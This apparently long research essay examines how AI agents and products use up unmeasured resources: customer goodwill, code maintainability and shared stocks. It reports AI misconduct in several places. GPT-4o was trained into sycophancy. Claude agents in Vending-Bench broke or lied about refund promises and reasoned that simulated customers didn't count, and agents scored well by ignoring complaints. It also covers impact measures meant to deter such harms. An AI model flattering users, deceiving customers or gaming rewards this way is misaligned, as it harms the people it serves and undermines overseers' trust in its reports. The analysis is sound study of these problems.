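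An agent that took 10 units every round can belong to a group whose pool collapsed, so an evaluator has to compare each agent's harvest with a sustainable share.

In September 2026, *Theory of Scene* extended the game to 120 rounds. In the fishery, the groups that worked out a division kept the pool full until the final rounds and then emptied it, which is the best plan when the end date is known. The groups that rejected arbitrary conventions and those that tested theories about each other lost their pools earlier. Both outcomes appear as a drop to zero on a graph of surviving pools, so distinguishing them requires the timing and the total harvest.

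Even with the best instructions, half of the groups had lost the other two pools, the pasture by round 12 and the polluted river by round 28. They harvested almost exactly the sustainable amount in ordinary rounds, then took nearly everything in a single round. In that round, the agents divided the whole pool by five instead of the sustainable half, so each took about 20 units instead of 10 and nothing was left to grow back.

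If only one of the five had made this mistake with a full pool, the group would have taken 60 units, and the remaining 40 would have doubled to 80. If four had made it in the same round, 10 units would have remained, and the pool could have recovered if everyone held back for a few rounds. The full pool is emptied in one round only if all five make the mistake, which is unusually likely when they are copies of one model looking at the same situation.

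This was a lapse in competence, since the group gained nothing by emptying the pool early. Unlike a business, which can often survive a bad week, a pool below its threshold never recovers, so a small risk in each round matters a great deal. If the risk was constant, losing half the rivers by round 28 implies a 2.4% chance of collapse per round. A group with that risk has a 75% chance of surviving 12 rounds, but only about a 5% chance of surviving 120. It would need to bring the risk below 0.6% to have an even chance of lasting 120.

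## Users' trust and goodwill

Goodwill is people's readiness to come back, to believe what a company tells them and to overlook a mistake. Like the shared fishery, it renews itself if nobody takes too much. But it builds slowly, nobody can count it, and a business that draws on it rarely loses money on the same day. If a café sells a regular a stale sandwich and doesn't apologize, it keeps the money from that sale but loses the next fifty sales, which never show up in its records.

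Companies can use up users' goodwill to gain clicks, ratings or cash almost immediately, for instance by putting more advertisements on a page. They usually decide whether to make such changes by running an A/B test, in which they show version A to one random group of users and version B to another, often for a few days or weeks, and keep the version that scores better.

With some invented numbers, version B has extra advertisements that raise clicks by 5% on the first day. Users gradually learn that the extra ones are poor, and their willingness to click falls towards a level 8% below where it started. If the fall has a time constant of 60 days, total clicks after t days, relative to version A, are

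1.05 × (1 − 0.08·(1 − e^(−t/60)))

The term in the inner brackets has the same form as the curve for a warming motor.

| Day | Change in willingness to click | Change in total clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +5.0% |
| 14 | −1.7% | +3.3% |
| 54 | −4.7% | 0 |
| 90 | −6.2% | −1.5% |
| Eventually | −8.0% | −3.4% |

A two-week test would favour B. If the testers compared total clicks since the start instead of the current daily rate, B would stay ahead until about day 132.

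### How Google measured what users had learned

The Google researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe how they measured this kind of loss on the company's search pages in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. They call a drop in users' inclination to click on ads "ads blindness" and a rise "ads sightedness".

Running an A/B test for longer gives users time to learn but doesn't isolate the effect of that learning. The difference between the groups on any day combines the immediate effect of seeing different advertisements that day with the effect of whatever users have learned over the previous months. The immediate effect is often much larger, and it shifts with the seasons and with other updates to the system. Even a small shift can hide the learned change. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to correct for these shifts with statistical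 models, so they changed the experiment.

1. Before the test, both groups see version A. Their behaviour should match, which checks that the random assignment worked.
2. For about three months, one group keeps seeing A while the other sees B.
3. Afterwards, both groups see A again. They now have identical pages, so any remaining difference in clicking comes from what the B group learned.

But nobody gets a result until the three months are over. To track the learning as it happened, the researchers added another group that also saw B. Each morning they replaced its members with a new random sample from a large pool of users who nearly always saw A. On any given day, the long-term B group and the fresh sample saw the same version and differed only in their histories. If the fresh sample clicked on 10 advertisements in every 1,000 and the long-term group clicked on 9.5, the long-term users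 had learned to click 5% less.

The team tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements in this way. Users became more or less willing to click depending on the quality of the advertisements, and their willingness approached a new level along curves like the one in the example above. One learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well.

The experiments identified users by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser. One worry is that browsers that keep their cookies for months belong to unusual people. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that the quality of the advertisements predicted the learned changes, which would be strange if a quirk of long-lived cookies had caused those changes. They also report negative controls and a sensible relationship between the size of a treatment and the size of its effect, both consistent with users learning.

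The learned effects were small compared with the immediate ones in most cases, but they were strong on smartphones. Google reduced the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. In 2011 the company had also changed the auction that selects and ranks ads, giving more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking.

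This is the best measured case of users losing goodwill, and no one schemed to cause it. A team that trusted its short tests would have kept adding advertisements, and so would an AI agent rewarded on the same tests.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chatbot developers collect users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, a quicker signal than clicks. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

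Before release, the new version generally did well on standard test sets, including those for behaviour. Users in a small A/B test also seemed to like it, judging by measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but the company had no pre-release test for it. OpenAI chose to go by the users' ratings over the testers' impressions.

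By Sunday 27 April, early usage and feedback had shown clearly that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI thinks the problem arose because several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One of the changes added thumbs ratings to the reward used in training. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to having "focused too much on short-term feedback" without fully accounting for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves.

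A thumbs-up usually arrives within moments of the reply. Someone who asks whether to quit their job can rate the answer immediately, but won't know for months whether the advice was good. Training on that rating has the same flaw as a reward that gives no value to the state at the end of an episode.

Still, the episode is only moderate evidence about depletion. The update was live for a few days, and neither account gives a figure for lost trust or users. It is also unclear whether a longer A/B test would have caught the problem. In the later account, OpenAI says its tests lacked the right signals, and a test that counts only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings doesn't measure whether the model is misleading people, however long it runs.

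OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch even when A/B tests look good. The last is probably the most useful, because it would have changed the decision in April.

### Do people tire of flattery?

If flattery depletes goodwill, people should like a flattering assistant at first and trust it less later. There is good evidence that they like it at first. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, in both hypothetical cases and live conversations.

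The second half has less support. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people in the United States. They randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one that presented several perspectives, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no assistant. Those with an assistant discussed a personal topic with it every other day.

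People with the sycophantic assistant felt more understood from the start than those in the neutral group, and the feeling grew faster. They also found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. In a separate experiment, 500 people had short, unlabelled conversations with all three assistants, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to.

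The sycophantic group was less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They did not spend less time with others. The lower satisfaction seems to come from comparing people with the AI. The neutral group felt more understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points, while in the sycophantic group the difference was only 0.13 points. In a further experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not lead participants to put more blame on the person they were in conflict with.

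A difference of 0.19 points is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory. If the difference holds up, though, the assistant's maker keeps its goodwill while the user loses some of a resource that the maker has no reason to monitor. Ratings, retention and willingness to take advice would all look healthy, so an evaluator who compared the company's position before and after would find no loss.

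Three weeks may also be too short for users to lose trust. Bad advice about a marriage or a career can take much longer to go wrong, and the study did not follow what happened to people who acted on it. The GPT-4o update irritated users within days, but its flattery was presumably cruder than that in the experiment. I tentatively think users catch obvious flattery quickly but not moderate flattery. That would be a problem, because training on ratings would then favor moderate flattery.

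### The refund that never arrived

In Vending-Bench 2, the simulated vending-machine business, a customer named Bonnie complained to Claude Opus 4.6. The website Claude World says the problem was an expired Snickers bar. Opus 4.6 promised her a refund of $3.50 but did not send it.

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026), a talk by a co-founder of Andon Labs, shows the model's reasoning. The model considered telling Bonnie that the payment was on its way, but rejected that as dishonest. It then decided to pay, since answering more of her emails would take time worth more than $3.50. It later reconsidered because "every dollar matters", and turned to finding cheaper suppliers. Along the way it did consider goodwill, calling the risk of bad reviews real, and judged that the time needed to process the refund mattered too.

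Whether that was a mistake depends on whether bad reviews could happen. In the original simulator, described in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), each product has a base level of sales, a reference price and a sensitivity to price. The simulator adjusts sales for the agent's price, the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety on offer, then adds random noise. The calculation doesn't include how the agent treated earlier customers.

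The second version of the game added refund requests, but its designers seem not to have added a penalty for ignoring them. In a Latent Space interview with the two founders, the host remarked that their system had no consequences for lying, and neither founder corrected him. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), customers in the competitive version almost always pick the cheapest option, so loyalty can have little effect on their choices.

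The simulator very likely didn't model customer trust as something the agent could use up. Bonnie could send more emails, but she couldn't stop buying snacks, and breaking its promise raised the agent's score by $3.50. The instructions also encouraged this behavior by telling the agent to do whatever it took to maximize its balance.

A small change to the sales formula would have reversed the incentive to ignore complaints. CEO-Bench already lets reputation affect later income. If a machine earns $1 on each item and an ignored customer buys one fewer item each week, the unpaid refund costs $52 over a year. Even with this change, an agent would still make more money by ignoring a complaint in the last three weeks, since it would lose at most three sales before the end.

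The case is still evidence about the model, which made a promise to a customer and chose not to keep it. How the model would act in a real shop is less clear. Claude Fable 5, a later model, reasoned in one run that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. Andon Labs found that a model behaved worse when told outright that it was in a simulation, and stopped misbehaving when told that only its ethics counted.

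Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview lied about refunds, but found no such lies from Opus 4.8, which also earned much less. The reported causes of its lower earnings are mostly bad management rather than honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did, accepted prices about twice as high, and often left its machine mostly empty.

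Andon Labs also thinks that when Opus 4.8 declined to act unethically, it did so from fear of the consequences, not on principle. In some runs it speculated about what punishments the simulation might contain. Such an agent would probably pay refunds in a simulator where lost trust cost money. That simulator would test business sense better, but it would still not show how the agent treats customers who cannot retaliate. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that Claude Opus 5, which won a later competition, ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

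An agent can also spend too much money to win goodwill. Andon Labs let Gemini 3.1 Pro run a real café in Stockholm, where a customer wrote to claim a 99% discount. The agent explained how to have the barista apply it. The café lost about $6,000 before fixed costs, partly because the agent ordered far too much stock. A score based only on customer satisfaction would have rewarded the discount.

### When a quick measure is good enough

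Running a three-month study before every decision is impractical. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) built a model that predicts the learned change from what a short test can measure, mainly the relevance of an advertisement and the quality of the page it links to. This is a serious answer to the complaint about short tests, because the model worked well enough for Google to use such predictions when judging changes to its advertising system.

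But that shortcut required years of long experiments. Each one gave the model a single data point, and Hohnhold and colleagues had so few that they warn about overfitting, where a model fits its own data well but new data badly. The model covered changes to which advertisements appeared, but the effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict. A company with a new kind of product, such as a chatbot that gives personal advice, has no past experiments like these to calibrate a model with.

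Common sense is not a reliable guide to goodwill, because cutting advertisements doesn't necessarily increase it. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Navdeep Sahni in which people who saw fewer advertisements in the main column of a search engine later used the search engine less. The decline took a while to appear and then lasted, so a short test could have missed it too. This is consistent with the Google result, because the Google study measured willingness to click on advertisements while Sahni's measured use of the whole service, and a relevant advertisement can be part of what people came for.

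Similarly, in the flattery experiment, how understood people felt in their first conversation predicted fairly well how understood they would feel three weeks later. It would have poorly predicted how satisfied they were with their friends, which had to be measured separately.

With GPT-4o, expert testers correctly sensed that something was off, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were misleading. Both were short-term measures, so speed alone doesn't explain the ratings' failure either. It is unclear how much weight testers' impressions deserve in general, because OpenAI doesn't report how many earlier updates felt off to someone and turned out fine.

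## Code that passes today and is harder to change tomorrow

Suppose an agent has to write a command-line tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. The quickest way is to build Python's file extensions and conventions into the search function, and the tool will pass its tests. The next request is to support JavaScript and C++. Later requests add searches that follow the structure of the code, then automatic fixes, and finally support for Go, Rust and Java. An agent that took the quick route has to rewrite much of the program at the second step and again at the fifth, while one that kept the language-specific parts separate from the start can add each language in one place.

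This is the running example in *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026). Both versions of the tool give the same answers on the first day, so they pass the same tests of behaviour. The hasty version is harder to change later, a problem programmers call technical debt. It is still a correct program, unlike the kernels that returned answers left in memory.

SlopCodeBench has 36 such problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint the agent starts a new session with a new specification and its own code from the previous checkpoint, but no record of the earlier conversation. A decline therefore can't come from the agent losing track of a long conversation. The agent never sees the tests, and the specification covers only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose the internal structure and then build on it at later checkpoints.

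### Measuring the state of the code

The benchmark scores the code itself in two ways. The first, structural erosion, measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. It relies on cyclomatic complexity (CC), a count of the independent paths through a function, which is roughly one plus the number of branching points. Each function f has a mass, and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

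mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f)

erosion = (mass of functions with CC > 10) / (mass of all functions)

Suppose the search tool has one large function of 36 lines with a complexity of 12, so its mass is 12 × 6 = 72. It also has six small functions of 16 lines with a complexity of 3, each with a mass of 12. Erosion is 72/144, or 0.5. If the agent adds JavaScript by inserting branches into the large function, that function grows to 64 lines and a complexity of 20. Its mass becomes 160, and erosion rises to 160/232, or 0.69. If the agent writes two more small functions instead, erosion falls to 72/168, or 0.43.

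The cut-off at 10 makes the score easy to game. Splitting the original large function into two functions of complexity 6 would reduce erosion to zero, whether or not the halves made sense separately.

The second score is verbosity:

verbosity = (lines flagged as wasteful or duplicated) / (all lines of code)

Verbosity is the fraction of a program's lines that are wasteful or duplicated. A set of 137 rules flags wasteful patterns, and a line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once. If a 1,000-line program has 300 wasteful lines and 200 duplicated ones, and 60 lines are both, its verbosity is (300 + 200 − 60) / 1,000 = 0.44.

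### What agents did to their own code

None of the 15 models solved any problem from start to finish. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%). A checkpoint counts as passed only if the tests from all earlier checkpoints also pass, so one early mistake can fail every checkpoint after it. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% when only the new tests counted, and 66.8% when only the core tests for each checkpoint counted.

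Erosion increased in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, a command-line resource manager, the main function Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. By the end, the function handled seven options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches.

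The average cost of a checkpoint also rose 2.2 times between the start and the end of a problem.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects written mainly by people, ranging from hobby projects to major frameworks. They sampled up to 30 versions of each.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 (median) |
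| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 (median) |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

The first two rows are more convincing than the next two. An agent's step adds a whole feature to a small new program, while a human project's step covers the changes between two sampled versions of a program that may be very large. The same amount of bad code changes the ratio much less in a large project. Human projects also became more verbose over time nearly as often as the agents' programs did.

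Telling the agents to write clean code helped at the start. One prompt that warned against giant functions, heavy nesting and needless checks lowered average erosion by 34% to 58% and verbosity by 28% to 36% in three GPT models. (These ranges agree with the paper's table of raw scores, but the abstract gives "up to a third" for both, and another passage gives 62.3% for initial erosion.) The code still got worse at about the same rate, roughly 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, except with GPT-5.4, which finished with better code than it started with.

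### Do the scores predict later failures?

If erosion measures how much harder a program has become to change, more eroded programs should fail more often at the next checkpoint. An appendix to the paper tests this with correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Measure at one checkpoint | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
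| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Share of duplicated code | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| Complexity of the worst function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion barely predicts whether the next change will succeed, and only weakly predicts its cost. Line count is a better predictor, but it is hard to interpret because programs are longest near the end of a problem, when they must also satisfy the most requirements. The 2.2-fold rise in cost may therefore have little to do with bad structure.

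Results for newer models were much the same in late November 2026, according to the leaderboard on the *SlopCode Bench* page of Snorkel AI, a company that helps fund the benchmark.

| Model and effort setting | Strict score | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 15.3% | 0.79 | 0.39 | $1.25 |
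| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| GPT-5.4, high, clean-code prompt | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |

GPT-6 Astra passed 32 checkpoints, three more than GPT-5.5. The run with the second-highest strict score has the worst erosion on the leaderboard, and the run with the least erosion has a strict score of only 9.2%. Models differ in ability as well as style, so this comparison isn't conclusive. But the same pattern appeared within models when the clean-code prompt lowered the strict score by an average of 2.4 points. GPT-5.5's score fell from 14.8% to 9.2%.

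The two scores describe untidy code well enough, but there is little evidence that they measure what an owner cares about, which is how easily the code can be changed later. Cleaner code might still help over fifty changes, but SlopCodeBench can't show this because it stops at eight.

### Could later tasks simply be harder?

Agents fail more often as SlopCodeBench problems go on. The share of checkpoints where they passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end. But the last checkpoint may be harder than the first however good the existing code is, and the benchmark has no run where an agent starts the last checkpoint from well-built code.

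*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) followed agents through longer stretches of real development. In each of its 100 tasks, agents start from one version of a Python project and work towards a later one, on average 233 days and 71 recorded changes away. An "architect" agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements. A "programmer" agent then changes the code without running the tests, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times.

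After round i, the progress aᵢ is the share of the gap in passing tests that the agents have closed, and it is negative if fewer tests pass than at the start. The overall score is a weighted average:

EvoScore = (γ·a₁ + γ²·a₂ + … + γᴺ·a_N) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

γ is at least 1, and values above 1 give later rounds more weight, the opposite of discounting in RL. Suppose one pair of agents scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 over three rounds and another scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The first pair wins by 0.50 to 0.47 when γ is 1, but the second wins by 0.53 to 0.46 when γ is 2. In the actual results, the GPT, DeepSeek and MiniMax models dropped in the rankings as γ increased, while the Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose.

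Most of the 20 models broke a previously passing test at some point in more than three-quarters of the tasks. Only two Claude Opus models avoided this in more than half of the tasks. On the problems the models solved, all 20 scored worse than the human developers on a standard maintainability index, although 15 of them beat the developers on surface style such as naming and line length.

This is good evidence that agents break things during long maintenance. It is weaker evidence that their earlier code made later changes harder, because the agents dealt with the easy requirements first, so the remaining ones were harder anyway.

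The widely repeated fall from 80% to 38% comes from *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first called EvoClaw. It divides the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of new functionality. To control for difficulty, it runs agents on these milestones in two ways. In the independent runs, every milestone starts from the developers' code, while in the continuous runs, the agent builds each milestone on its own earlier work.

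The score for a milestone is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it stays low if either is low. Recall is the share of the required new tests that the agent makes pass. Precision is the number of tests it fixes divided by the number it fixes or breaks, so an agent that fixes 15 and breaks 15 has a precision of about 0.5.

Scores were above 80% in the independent runs, but the best score in the continuous runs was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Both kinds of run used the same milestones, so harder tasks can't explain the drop. Recall kept accumulating at a nearly steady rate as the work went on, but the gains in precision levelled off. So the agents could still add features while the number of broken tests grew.

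Even so, the drop doesn't show that the agents' code was hard to change. A program that already fails some of its tests will score badly however tidy it is. The continuous agents also worked through many milestones in one long run, periodically summarizing their own history, so some of the drop may come from the agents' memory rather than from the code.

### The same task from two starting points

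In the best test so far, *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (October 2026), Pan, Zhang and colleagues built 100 sequences of three real maintenance tasks from 50 Python projects. They gave an agent each later task twice, once on code containing the developers' earlier changes and once on code containing the agent's own. Every attempt used a fresh session, the same instructions and the same hidden tests. Across five coding systems, each run with two models, this produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

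Agents' success rate on new tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. The gap grew to 14.0 points when the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass. On the first task of each sequence, where both groups start from the same code, the own-code group scored 1.8 points higher, so the later gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers then separated the cases by whether the agent's starting code was already failing earlier tests.

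| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

Success here means passing the new tests and all the earlier ones. Where the agent's code was sound, the disadvantage disappeared. Pan and colleagues conclude that the technical debt agents leave is mainly broken behaviour, and that the structure of their code does little harm. Size, complexity and the number of dependent parts didn't predict which sound code would cause trouble.

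That conclusion is slightly stronger than the data support. On the new task alone, sound agent code was 1.4 points worse, with a margin of error from 4.0 points worse to 1.1 points better, so a small disadvantage remains possible. The tasks were also small, with a median developer change of 17 lines, and three changes in a row may be too few for bad structure to matter.

Much of the damage also comes from ordinary incompetence rather than depletion in the strict sense. In 28% of the cases with an inherited failure, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task. In another 38%, the code ran but gave wrong answers. A better test of the previous task would have caught these failures. But an owner without such a test can't tell them from depletion, because in both cases the agent reports that it has finished, nothing visibly breaks, and the next change is more likely to fail.

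One of their examples is closer to a real case. Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model, had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3. The developer had fixed an outdated command once for the whole file. The agent fixed only the places that the task exercised, and its version passed the tests for that task and the next. The third task then failed because newer code in the file relied on the general fix. But that code came from the project's real history, where the general fix existed. Somebody extending the agent's version would presumably have noticed that the fix was missing.

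In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that agents usually did worse when building on agent-written code than on human code, even when the agent-written code passed its tests. They deleted the bodies of some functions in real projects and had agents rewrite them until the existing tests passed. The same agents then tried to resolve a real issue in both the rewritten code and the human original. Across 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the agents did worse on the agent-written code in 12, better in three and equally well in one. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7.

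The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Patel and colleagues also found that complexity measures of the inherited code didn't explain the gap. That code differed most clearly from the human version in how it checked inputs or handled errors, such as by silently returning nothing where the human version raised an error. The old tests missed these differences in behaviour, but only about a fifth of the failures examined could be traced to them, and most of the rest remain unexplained. The human version also had an advantage because the tests for the second task came from developers who were working with it.

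### If rewriting is cheap

Keeping code easy to change is worth as much as it saves in time and money. When a team needed two years to replace a tangled program, owners had good reason to keep their code from getting tangled. If an agent can write a replacement overnight for a few dollars, it may be sensible to let the code decay and start again, as an owner might replace a $5 kernel after a software update.

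Some of the evidence supports this. GPT-5.5 spent an average of about $8 on a whole SlopCodeBench problem. If a checkpoint cost $1 at the start and $2.20 at the end, a $5 rewrite that brought the cost back down to $1 would pay for itself after five more checkpoints. A rewrite probably wouldn't lower the cost that far, since a larger program takes longer to read even when it is well organized, but these sums are trivial next to an engineer's wages. Clean-code prompts raised costs and lowered scores. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, agents processed only about 3% more text when working from their own code, on tasks they solved from both starting points.

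Rewriting a program is difficult because the new version has to reproduce everything the old one did. At the first checkpoint of a SlopCodeBench problem, agents write from scratch, as they would in a rewrite, and the published ratios imply that they passed all the tests there only about a quarter of the time. A replacement for the finished program would have to meet every checkpoint's requirements at once.

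The agent also has to know what those requirements are. Deng and colleagues found that the original issue reports and change descriptions in their seven projects were often too vague or out of date to work from. They had an AI reconstruct the specifications from the developers' finished code, and people then checked them. In a project like that, the old code is the most complete record of what the program should do, and it is harder to read when it is tangled. Even after a rewrite, stored data and other people's programs still depend on the old program's quirks.

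Agents in SlopCodeBench were free to start over, but the code they changed at a checkpoint, relative to the size of the program, fell from 97% early in a problem to 30% late in it. The most direct evidence would come from comparing agents told to rewrite the code with agents told to extend it, but none of these benchmarks does that.

For now, the argument is strongest for small programs with thorough tests, where an owner can check a replacement in minutes. An SWE-Milestone task has an average of 6,218 existing tests that must keep passing, and an owner with a suite like that can worry less about untidy functions. An agent that deletes tests or leaves new behaviour untested is a more serious problem, because the owner will need those tests to check the next rewrite.

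## Impact measures: scoring what an action puts out of reach

Measures of motor temperature, fatigue damage and code erosion each track one resource, and someone had to know beforehand that the resource mattered. An impact measure is meant to work without that knowledge, by scoring how much an action changes what the agent can still reach or achieve. Researchers developed the main impact measures between 2017 and 2020, hoping to train agents that would leave alone the many things their designers had forgotten to mention.

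### Task reward minus a penalty

The measures share one structure. Krakovna and colleagues write the agent's total reward at each step as

r − β·d(s, s′)

Here r is the task reward, s is the state the agent has reached, and s′ is the baseline state. The deviation d measures how far s departs from s′, and β is the weight on the penalty.

With a suitable weight β, the agent breaks the eggs for the omelette but spares the vase. Suppose any breakage counts as a deviation of 0.2, the shortcut that breaks the vase saves 1 point, and the omelette earns 50. If β is 20, the penalty for a breakage is 4 points, so the agent walks round the vase and still makes the omelette. If β is 3, the penalty is 0.6 points and the agent breaks the vase. If β is 300, the penalty is 60 points and the agent doesn't make the omelette.

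### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. It penalizes the agent for every later change, including changes other people make. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry diner. Eating the dish is irreversible, so an agent with this baseline can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

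The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The diner would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But if the agent's task is to rescue a vase that is about to fall off the end of a belt, the vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. The agent can collect its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt to stop the penalty, which researchers call offsetting.

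*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a third option, the stepwise inaction baseline. It compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, so the agent is penalized for an effect once, when it causes it.

The choice matters a good deal for a resource stock. Suppose a tank holds 10 litres and leaks 1 litre an hour. The agent takes 2 litres in the first hour and none afterwards. If the deviation is simply the number of litres missing, the charges are:

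| Baseline | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Inaction | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Stepwise inaction | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Only the stepwise total equals the amount the agent took. The starting-state baseline also penalizes the agent for the leak. Under either of the first two baselines, the penalty for taking the same 2 litres is larger the earlier the agent takes them, so the agent has a reason to delay even when the timing doesn't matter to anyone.

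### Two ways to measure the deviation

Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, counts the states that an agent can no longer get to. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy achieves

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already in y and 0 if it can never get there. In the undiscounted version γ is 1, and R is the probability of ever reaching y, however long it takes. The deviation is then

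d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where the sum runs over every state x in the set of all states S, and |S| is the number of those states. In words, it is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. The max discards states that have become easier to reach.

A cruder measure would check only whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. Once it can't, the penalty is at its maximum, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. If the baseline is the starting state and the stock never refills, using the first unit would trigger the full penalty, and using the rest would add nothing.

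Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, counts goals instead of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent never has to pursue and which may be random. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could still collect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a. The agent's reward becomes

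R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s), with scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is the task reward and λ plays the part of β. Dividing by the scale stops the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

AUP is based on the idea that spilled paint gets in the way of every goal that involves a clean floor, which may include the goal the designer should have specified but didn't. An agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will therefore often stay able to pursue the right one. Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one auxiliary goal for each state. AUP also penalizes gains in ability, because otherwise an agent about to be switched off could block the switch without penalty.

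### A stock of ten units

Suppose an agent has 10 units of a resource that never refills. At each step it can spend units or do nothing, and states differ only in the number of units left, so there are 11 states. With 7 units left, the agent can still reach eight states, and after spending one unit it can reach seven. Undiscounted relative reachability with the stepwise baseline therefore gives a penalty of 1/11, or about 0.09, for each unit spent, whether it is the first or the last.

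Suppose AUP uses a single auxiliary goal, a job that uses 3 units at once, gives a reward of 1, and is available only once. An agent with 4 units can do the job whether or not it spends one first, so the penalty for spending one is zero. When the stock falls from 3 to 2, the job becomes impossible and the penalty is 1 (or very slightly less, with discounting). The agent can then spend the last two units without penalty, because the job is already impossible.

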